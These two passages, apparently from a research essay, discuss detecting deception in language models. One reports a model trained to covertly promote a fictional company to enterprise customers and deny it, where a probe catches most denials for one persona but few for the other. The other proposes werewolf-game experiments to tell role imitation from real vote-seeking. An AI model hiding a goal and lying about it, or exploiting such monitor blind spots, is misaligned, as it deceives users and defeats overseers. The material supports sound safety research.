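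Role-play also complicates the use of probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with free users. A probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest the persona for free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, a probe detects what the current persona believes, and an honest result for one persona doesn't show that another is honest.

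In the five-player game, an experimenter could replace "werewolf" and "villager" with neutral labels, without changing the winning conditions, and see whether Eve still deceives. They could also give her a listener who distrusts clever arguments but follows simple requests. A model that is imitating a stock villain should keep making clever accusations, while one that is trying to win votes should switch to simple requests. A model that improvises the villain's role well might switch too, so switching would be weaker evidence of trying to win votes than failing to switch would be of imitation.
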